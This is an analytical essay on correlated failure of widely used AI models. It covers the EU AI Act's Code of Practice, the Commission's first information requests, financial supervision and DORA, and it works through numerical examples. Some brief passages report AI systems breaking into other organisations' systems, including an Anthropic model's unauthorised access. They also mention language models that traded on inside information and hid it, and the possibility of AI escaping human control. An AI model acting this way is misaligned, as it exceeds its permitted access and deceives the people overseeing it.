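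Most of this concerns capabilities. The examples under Measure 7.5 are new ways to improve models, more efficient designs, reasoning that humans find harder to follow, and techniques for training across many locations. They do not include a sharp rise in the number of firms that depend on similar models, though that would also change the landscape in the ordinary sense.

The rules on incidents with similar models come closest to dealing with a shared flaw. If one company's model became known for describing healthy suppliers as insolvent, providers of models with similar capabilities and tendencies would have to consider whether theirs did the same. These rules help only after a first failure has occurred and someone has recognised and reported it as a failure of the model.

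### Lighter duties for a model like an existing one

Appendix 2 reduces a provider's duties when a new model is no riskier than an existing one that Samwald and colleagues call a "safe reference model". The existing model must have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the full assessment. The provider must also know enough about that model's design and behaviour, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

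The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. There must be no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that materially increases the risk.

A model that qualifies for a particular risk does not need an independent external evaluation of that risk before release, and the provider does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider is also exempt from the six-monthly update. The provider must still identify and assess the risks.

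This is sensible for severe hazards. If a model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, a second model with no greater skill will not make such an attack much more likely. However, the second model can make correlated failure worse because it is so similar to the first.

Suppose 150 of the 300 manufacturers rely on model A and the other 150 on a rival's model, C. Each model has a 1% chance in any week of wrongly identifying the supplier as insolvent, and the errors are independent. The supplier fails only if it loses more than 200 orders, so both models have to be wrong in the same week. The chance of this is 0.01% per week, or about once in 190 years.

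The provider of A now releases B, a cheaper model with the same flaws, and all of C's customers switch to it. Whenever A is wrong, B is too, and all 300 manufacturers cancel. The supplier's chance of failing rises to 1% a week, or about one failure every two years.

| | Half use A, half use C | Half use A, half use B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given manufacturer gets the wrong answer | 1% a week | 1% a week |
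| Chance that the supplier fails | 0.01% a week | 1% a week |

B would pass a benchmark comparison with A because the two models score the same. But the danger to the supplier increased because B's customers came from C, and it would not have changed if they had come from A. Testing B alone cannot show this difference.

A provider can avoid this mistake under Appendix 2 if it has already identified correlated failure as a systemic risk. It would then have to ask whether B's spread created a materially different scenario, and B might lose its lighter treatment for that risk. But providers make this comparison separately for each risk they have identified, so a provider that dropped correlated failure during the open search has no reason to make it for that risk.

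The reference model can belong to another company if the provider has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. A provider could then justify less scrutiny of its own model by documenting in detail how closely it resembles a competitor's. Appendix 2 accounts for the possibility that similar models share problems. If a reference model loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another or to carry out the duties it had skipped. During those months, a flaw in the reference model could also be present in the provider's model.

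### The drafts and the dispute over fundamental rights

The Future of Life Institute publishes the chapter with a statement from the chairs and vice-chairs, who say the Commission appointed them nine months earlier as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. During those months, discrimination was dropped from the risks that every signatory has to assess.

The first draft, of November 2024, treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside dangers such as cyber offence and loss of control. By March 2025, assessing discrimination had become optional. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers of general-purpose AI models and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. It no longer contained performance indicators, and stakeholders were told not to expect any in the final version.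 The drafters planned to revise the draft again using an EU survey, workshops with providers and working group meetings.

The Act's negotiators objected to that draft in their letter to Virkkunen. Their objection had a basis in the Act, since the definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights.

The final text partly addresses it. Risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types in the open search, and the examples that signatories must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. A provider can no longer leave these risks out of its search, but it can still decide that none of them is systemic. For example, if its new model is less biased than the previous one, it can argue that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities, an argument it cannot use to exclude cyber offence.

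The chairs and vice-chairs emphasise frontier capabilities, so it makes sense to put cyberattacks and biological weapons on the fixed list and leave discrimination, which less capable systems also cause, to the open search. Appendix 1.4 gives further grounds for the fixed list, including "international approaches" and Recital 110 of the Act.

These further grounds are weaker. Recital 110 lists dangers identified by international approaches, including harmful bias and discrimination as well as chain reactions. It therefore supports the four specified risks but does not explain why the Code gives the other dangers no fixed place. The recital also mentions economic security, which the Code includes only as an example for the open search.

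The dispute over discrimination bears on correlated failure because a bias that many models share can exclude the same people wherever those models are used. Restoring discrimination to the fixed list would have made providers look harder for bias in their own models, but not necessarily check whether other models shared it. A provider can test whether its model undervalues applicants with unusual careers without asking whether employers across the industry use models that do the same.

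### Frameworks in practice

Published safety frameworks mostly deal with severe hazards. The categories in Microsoft's framework overlap with three of the Code's four specified risks, and OpenAI's internal scale has a separate rating for cyber capabilities. A company can use these categories in the Code's process with little change. A framework for correlated failure would need different measurements, such as the number of firms in an industry that rely on the model for the same decision.

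Signatories must give the AI Office their complete Framework within five business days of approving it, and normally a complete Model Report by the time they release a model. They have to publish only summaries, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries. A hospital director or a manufacturer may therefore be unable to find out whether a provider considered shared errors and dismissed them, or never considered them.

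### The first information requests

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began in August, describes the extra duties as addressing risks of large-scale harm. It lists the four specified risks and a fifth, "threats to fundamental rights", as examples, but does not mention correlated failure. The announcement does not change the Code, but it suggests that the Commission considers systemic risk broader than the four specified risks. A signatory that routinely found no systemic risk to fundamental rights might have to explain why.

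The Commission used its new powers within the month to make its first information requests, though lawyers give different dates for them. Mätzler, who writes from experience representing providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August.

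The later date, 29 August, cannot be right. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), published the same day, reports that a Commission spokesman also confirmed the requests. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn comments on the Commission's aims, since 29 August was a Saturday and Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) says she wrote them the following weekend. The Commission's statements establish the week, which began on Monday 24 August, but not the day.

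The requests covered two subjects. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. She described four topics:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft of a model by people or by AI
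- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

All four have counterparts in the Code's chapter, and the first three have little to do with correlated failure. The fourth, monitoring, could reveal it, since a provider that studies how customers use its model may notice many firms relying on it for the same decision. It is not public whether the AI Office asked about this. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, but the public descriptions do not mention errors shared by several providers' models.

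The Commission did not at first name the recipients. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, connects the requests with the Hugging Face attack and with an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. According to the same report, the AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's October description of the requests closely matches her August one, so they may be the same requests.

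Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, which happened while the companies were testing their models. The Code is clearer on this point because signatories agree to assess risks during development as well as after release, and to track serious incidents throughout a model's life.

Virkkunen's own account of the dangers fits the severe-hazard reading. According to cash.ch, she said the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity, and she warned of biological weapons and of powerful models in the hands of terrorists. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, so it was natural for the AI Office to start with hazards of this kind. Its first requests are therefore better evidence of what it considers urgent than of what it thinks the law covers.

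If a provider does not answer a request from the European Commission, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Fines for breaching the rules on general-purpose AI models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. Under a 2026 implementing regulation, it must specify the technical means by which the provider gives it access, which can include access to source code. The regulation also allows it to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

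The European Commission has also opened a channel for downstream providers, the firms that use the models, to report suspected infringements by the provider of the underlying model. The software firm in Lyon could use it if the model kept giving its customers wrong answers about solvency, but it would have to allege that the provider had broken the Act. A model can give a wrong answer without its provider having broken any rule.

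## Whether duties on single providers can limit correlated failure

Even a provider that follows every measure in the Code may not know which rival models fail on the same cases as its own, or how many banks, hospitals and power companies depend on its model. It could buy access to the rival models and run its own tests on them, but it cannot inspect their training data.

### Three providers under the same limit

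Suppose a regulator allows each model a failure rate of at most 1%, and providers A, B and C all meet the limit. A bank uses A's model to check payments for fraud. To be safe, it also buys B's and C's models, runs every payment through all three and follows the majority.

| Per 100,000 payments | A alone | All three, independent errors | All three, failing on the same 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | about 30 | 1,000 |
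| Payments on which the models disagree | – | about 2,970 | 0 |

If the models fail on the same cases, the bank pays for three models but makes as many mistakes as it would with one. It may be worse off, because three matching answers look more trustworthy than one. The backups still help if A's service goes down, since the bank can switch to B.

A 1% limit on each model's failure rate also caps joint failures at 1%, because the three models cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. But this is an inefficient way to prevent joint failures, since getting down to 30 wrong decisions while the errors still coincide would require each provider to make its model more than 30 times as reliable.

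Somebody who could compare the results of all three models case by case would find the problem quickly. On a common test of 10,000 payments, each model would fail about 100. If the errors were independent, there would be only about a 1% chance that all three models got even one of the same payments wrong. Here, because the models fail on the same payments, all three would get about 100 wrong. Each provider's own report would show only a 1% failure rate. Real models lie between these extremes, and an evaluator would have to allow for cases that are hard for every model. But the Commission can already evaluate models itself, and it could test several of them on the same cases.

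### Widening the concept

Hacker and colleagues want the law to recognise correlated failures as systemic risks. They derive four dimensions of systemic risk from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems:

- **Scale and scope:** the harm affects a large part of a system, beyond a few individuals.
- **Collective harm:** the damage can exceed the sum of the individual harms, for instance when an institution stops working.
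- **Irreversibility:** the damage may be long-lasting or permanent.
- **Complexity:** failures spread through connections that make the outcome at least partly unpredictable.

The shared-failure case, in which several hundred manufacturers cancel their orders with a sound supplier, fits three of these well. Each wrong answer does little harm alone, but together they close a company, which may never reopen, and its other customers suffer too. The case is weakest on scale. Hacker and colleagues treat even a grave error about one person, such as ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered children, as an individual harm if such errors remain exceptional. One supplier's bankruptcy might also count as an individual harm.

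They also distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise. The first two are the forms of correlated failure described at the start, in which a single widely used model fails or several models fail together. At the third level, a model becomes part of a large platform. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent. The fourth level concerns models used inside institutions such as courts, banks and police forces. For example, if a police force decides where to patrol using a predictive model based on past records, the model can carry biases from those records into new decisions.

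In this scheme, variants (i) and (ii) of the shared-failure case, which involve one popular model, belong to the single-model level. Variant (iii), in which several providers' models share a flaw, belongs to the multi-model level. The AI Act classifies only single models, so it has no counterpart to the multi-model level.

Hacker and colleagues' main legal proposal is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the thresholds that determine which models trigger duties for their providers. A legislator could then acknowledge that an old, cheap model poses systemic risk and still exempt its provider. The thresholds could depend on training computation, benchmark results, release date or company size. Legitimate reasons for such limits include sparing small firms, giving providers a clear rule and concentrating enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. Hacker and colleagues think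 none of these reasons shows that the exempted models are harmless.

Separating correlated failure from severe hazard would make the law clearer. The hospital director who reads that a model's systemic risks are acceptable would at least know whether the assessment covered shared errors. But the separation alone would not protect anyone from variant (ii) if the thresholds continued to depend on capability. It would do even less about variant (iii), since each of the suggested thresholds applies to one model or one company at a time. A threshold for correlated failure would have to be based on the number of firms that rely on any model in a group of similar ones.

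They would widen the definition further by dropping the restriction to the most advanced models and the requirement of a significant impact on the Union market. Until the legislator makes these changes, they suggest that guidelines or a new recital explain that market impact includes effects on fundamental rights. They also want companies to assess AI and platform risks together. When Microsoft assesses the chatbot in its search engine Bing, for instance, it should examine both how often the model errs and how the search engine's reach turns those errors into a problem for society.

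### Objections to a wider duty

Critics already find the concept too vague. According to Hacker and colleagues, Griffin argues that the Act mixes technical risk, social risk and uncertainty in a single term that is hard to measure. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem" in which computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can each identify systemic risks by legitimate methods but reach incompatible results, and regulators have no principled way to choose between them. Palumbo objects on constitutional grounds that vague terms leave political choices to officials, whereas financial supervisors work with relatively explicit mandates and indicators.

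The four dimensions don't fully answer these critics, because Hacker and colleagues attach no numbers to them. A provider would still have to guess how many bankruptcies make a harm large enough. But correlated failure is easier to define than most social harms. An evaluator can count how often models fail on the same cases and how many firms use them, although people may disagree about how much overlap is too much.

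Critics also object that platform rules, financial regulation, and media and electoral law already require various assessments, so companies may have to repeat work or follow conflicting instructions. This is a good reason to coordinate the assessments, but a weaker reason not to assess correlated failure, since no existing assessment compares errors across providers' models in every sector.

The strongest objection is that providers would carry burdens for harms they do not control. Many harms arise in the products and decisions built on a model, and a provider cannot tell a manufacturer how many orders to cancel. A provider's responsibility for correlated failure could also change with a competitor's sales. Suppose providers A and B have models that share a flaw, a different 60 banks use each model, and a regulator wants no more than 100 banks exposed to any one flaw. Together the models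 expose 120 banks, though neither provider exceeds the limit alone. Repairing either model would bring the number down to 60, so each provider has a reason to wait for the other. Someone with authority over both would have to decide which one acts.

A duty to supply information would avoid most of this difficulty. Providers could give an authority their case-by-case test results and what they know about their customers, and the authority would compare what different providers submitted. Each provider would have to prevent errors only in its own models. This would be a much lighter duty than keeping the whole system safe, but it would require an authority able to use the information.

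### Supervising the system

The alternative is to leave the AI Act to severe hazards and give correlated failure to supervisors who already look at whole systems. In finance, these are the macroprudential authorities. The December 2025 report by Cecchetti and colleagues for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers is the most detailed account of what they might do. It works with five sources of systemic risk. Common exposure, interconnectedness and leverage appeared earlier in connection with banks. The other two are:

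- **Liquidity mismatch:** banks and other firms owe money that creditors can demand at once but own assets they cannot sell quickly. The danger is greatest when creditors suddenly start to worry about assets they had considered safe.
- **Lack of substitutes:** a critical service has so few suppliers that customers have nowhere to go if one fails.

Cecchetti and colleagues then ask how eleven properties of today's AI could contribute to these sources. The table follows their order of importance.

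| Property of AI | How it could create systemic risk | Sources it contributes to |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to monitor | Neither users nor authorities can see how dependent firms are on each other | All five |
| Few providers | Firms depend on a few hubs that are costly to replace | Four, including interconnectedness and lack of substitutes |
| Uniform models | Firms hold similar positions and react alike to shocks | Four, including common exposure and leverage |
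| Excessive trust | Users follow a model blindly, then abandon it after an error | Chiefly common exposure, interconnectedness and liquidity mismatch |
| Speed | Reactions spread faster and are harder to stop | Chiefly common exposure, interconnectedness and leverage |
| Opacity | People can use AI to conceal what they are doing | Common exposure, interconnectedness, liquidity mismatch |
| Malicious use | A manipulator persuades many investors to take one position and bets against it | Common exposure, interconnectedness, liquidity mismatch |
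| Hallucinations | Many firms act on the same false information | Common exposure, liquidity mismatch |
| Reliance on past data | Models underestimate rare disasters, so firms take too much risk | Common exposure, liquidity mismatch |
| Untested legal status | A court ruling makes a provider's model unusable | Lack of substitutes |
| Inscrutability | Surprising behaviour makes users rush to close positions | Liquidity mismatch |

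Two further properties are hypothetical. AI could escape human control, and people could come to rely on it so much that they can no longer do the work themselves. Each could contribute to every source of systemic risk except leverage.

Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the number of sources a property contributes to does not measure how dangerous it is. A property that contributes to one source could do more damage than another that contributes to four. The table is also not a forecast. In a survey from spring 2023, most EU banks did not use AI for the listed purposes or plan to do so soon, though that is a long time ago for AI. Uniformity also predates AI, as four companies already supply more than half the market for financial risk-management systems.

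#### The proposed tools

Several proposals would adjust existing rules for financial firms. Supervisors could require banks to hold more capital against operational failures, and more cash or easily sold assets in case depositors withdraw money faster. They could add a surcharge for a bank that uses AI carelessly and review the limits on large exposures. Central banks might have to lend to more kinds of institution, and more quickly.

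In financial markets, authorities could make more use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far. They could also revise the rules on insider trading, because language models in an experiment traded on inside information and hid it from people. With labels on investment funds and insurance policies, customers would know when a firm relies on AI.

Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest that AI providers should have "skin in the game", meaning that they bear part of the loss if their systems do harm. Financial firms that use AI would have to show that they understand the risks. A provider can bear losses only if the law clearly establishes who is responsible. Insurers might then cover AI losses, but supervisors would have to make sure that this did not concentrate the risk in a few insurers.

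The remaining proposals would give supervisors more specialist staff, more computing power and preferably their own AI tools, and would make their financial-stability departments responsible for AI instead of leaving it to IT alone. Countries could share the cost of testing models. Supervisors who depend on commercial AI would have to rely on the industry's assurances, as they did with complex derivatives before 2008. If they used the same models as the banks, they might also miss the same risks.

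Unlike model tests, capital and circuit breakers work even if nobody knows which models share a flaw. A bank with enough capital can absorb a loss from a wrong valuation whether the cause was A's model, B's model or an analyst's mistake. A trading halt gives people time to notice that every program is selling for the same mistaken reason. But circuit breakers can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit, and trading may move to another country.

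Cecchetti and colleagues think that existing tools, suitably adjusted, are probably enough to keep the financial system resilient, but that concentrated providers and uniform models may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework for banks. Those are the properties most closely connected with correlated failure, so their reassurance applies least to that risk. Macroprudential authorities also have no power over AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. They could make banks hold more capital against A's errors, but they could not order A to correct them.

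Outside finance, the alternative hardly exists. No authority monitors how the manufacturers in the shared-failure case would all respond to the same wrong answer. A hospital's nearest equivalent to a capital buffer would be spare staff who could read the scans themselves, since capital cannot make up for a missed tumour.

### The "high-risk" category

Cecchetti and colleagues write that the AI Act protects individuals and therefore cannot deal with most sources of systemic risk. This is truer of the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI than of Chapter V, its chapter on models, which explicitly concerns harm to society. The high-risk rules may therefore not be a better place to address financial dangers.

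Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024), in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the high-risk category leaves out financial systemic risk. They examined the draft as it stood in February 2023, when it did not yet have a chapter on models with systemic risk. The only financial use in the draft's high-risk category was judging the creditworthiness of individuals, which was included because of possible discrimination. The adopted Act adds risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but these also concern how a company treats individual customers.

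Two EU principles might justify the omission. One is technology neutrality, under which AI needs new rules only if existing ones do not cover the danger. Keller and colleagues reply that existing and proposed financial rules did not cover it. Supervisors applied the label "systemically important" almost exclusively to banks, insurers and market infrastructure, and had incomplete data on which outside suppliers financial firms depended on. The other principle is proportionality, which limits regulation to serious risks. Keller and colleagues do not accept that giving priority to other risks justified leaving out a threat to the whole financial system.

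An assessment focused on discrimination can miss the risk of correlated failure. Suppose 50 banks use the same tool to evaluate borrowers, and it treats applicants of every background alike but overestimates how many could repay in a recession. The assessment would find nothing wrong, yet all 50 banks would make too many bad loans at the same time.

Extending the high-risk category would only partly close the gap, because its duties also apply to one system at a time. Fifty separate assessments would not show the banks' total bad loans. Keller and colleagues themselves mention the danger that common rules for AI can make models more alike. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, international capital standards relied heavily on credit-rating agencies, so banks that followed the standards shared the agencies' mistakes. If every provider trained its model to pass the same official test, the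 models might all share the flaws that the test missed.

Keller and colleagues hope that the EU will strengthen its macroprudential tools. Passador and Bravi (2025), in *AI Meets Financial Regulation*, propose closer cooperation between the AI Office and the European Central Bank. The AI Office can examine the models, and the central bank can find out which banks use them and for what.

### What DORA covers

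The EU already regulates the financial sector's dependence on technology companies through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. These firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before signing a contract for an important function, they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. They also need a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function without interrupting their business.

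DORA also lets the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate some suppliers as critical. The criteria include how a large failure at the supplier would affect the stability of financial services, how important the firms that depend on it are, and whether those firms could switch to another supplier. One of the authorities then oversees each critical supplier and can request information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. Unlike the AI Act's rules for models, DORA therefore addresses dependence across a whole sector.

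Cecchetti and colleagues are more critical, writing that DORA applies to critical suppliers only for their cloud computing and does not account for the systemic risks those suppliers create. But the law covers digital and data services generally, and systemic impact is one of its criteria for designating a supplier as critical. Their criticism describes DORA's purpose better than its wording. DORA is meant to keep services secure and running, and an AI model that stays online but gives plausible wrong answers may not cause the kind of incident DORA was written for.

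The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all also sell access to AI models, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the list therefore covers the company that hosts the model but not the one that trained it. Designating OpenAI would bring it under closer oversight, but the overseer would not automatically compare its model's errors with those of rival models.

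### Stress tests, registers and substitution plans

A stress test for AI could use an outage as the hypothetical shock. Suppose provider A's model becomes unavailable for three days, and each of 300 firms plans to switch to provider B. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but if B has room for only 50 new customers, 250 of the plans will fail. Only someone who reads the plans together can know this in advance.

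A test of how firms respond to wrong answers is harder to run but more relevant to shared failure. The supervisor could give every firm's staff the same false assessment of a borrower or supplier, as if it came from their AI tool, and record what they would do. The supervisor would learn how many firms check the answer and how much they would sell or cancel in total, but not how likely the error is. Firms may also be more careful in a test than on an ordinary day.

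Supervisors can use dependency registers to decide where to run such tests. The registers would have to identify the underlying model, because 20 software firms listed in one could all be selling access to the same model. They would also need to record what the model is used for, since a bank that uses it to draft emails depends on it much less than one that uses it to approve loans. Even a perfect register could not show that models from A, B and C make the same mistakes, so supervisors would need to combine it with the case-by-case comparison of errors to find which firms are exposed to the same flaw.

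Substitution plans protect against outages, bankruptcies and court rulings. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that changing providers can be expensive, and Keller and colleagues warn that a firm may become locked in if no alternative exists or the systems are incompatible. A plan is therefore worth little until the firm has tried it. It protects least against wrong answers, because a firm switches only after it notices a problem. In the three-provider example, the firm would then switch to a model with the same flaw.

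### The cost of diversity

Supervisors could go further and require firms to use different models. This would directly reduce common exposure, but the alternatives may be less accurate. Suppose all 300 manufacturers use model A, which gives them all a wrong answer in 1% of weeks. A supervisor makes half of them switch to model D, whose errors are independent of A's. As in the banking example, damage grows with the square of the number of firms that fail. The table shows the result for different failure rates of D.

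| | All use A | Half use D, 1% failure rate | Half use D, 2% | Half use D, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wrong answers a week | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Chance that all 300 are wrong | 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Chance that at least 150 are wrong | 1% | 1.99% | 2.98% | 3.97% |
| Expected damage | 900 | 455 | 684 | 914 |

If D is as accurate as A, diversity halves the expected damage. If D fails 2% of the time, diversity is still worthwhile, although the average number of errors rises by half. At 3%, D's additional errors outweigh the benefit.

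The result also depends on how many lost orders the supplier can survive. If it fails only after losing more than 200, diversity makes its failure far less likely in every column. If losing 100 is enough to make it fail, diversity makes its failure more likely even when D is as good as A, because an error in either model would then cause it. A regulator would need to know roughly what the supplier's limit is before requiring anyone to switch.

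This trade-off is realistic, because in both the RewardBench comparison and the hiring simulation described earlier, the models with less correlated errors were less accurate. Models from different companies often share errors, so a rule that simply required two providers could lower accuracy without making errors less correlated.

A firm can avoid much of the loss of accuracy by using D as a second opinion. Suppose it asks both models whether suppliers are solvent, and an employee investigates whenever they disagree. If D fails 3% of the time, both models are wrong on about 30 of 100,000 questions, compared with 1,000 errors from A alone. The employee has to investigate about 3,940 disagreements, and the benefit depends on resolving them correctly. The extra work may be worthwhile for a bank deciding on large loans. A manufacturer checking hundreds of small suppliers may prefer to accept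 A's errors, since it would pay for all the extra work while much of the benefit went to the suppliers and their other customers.
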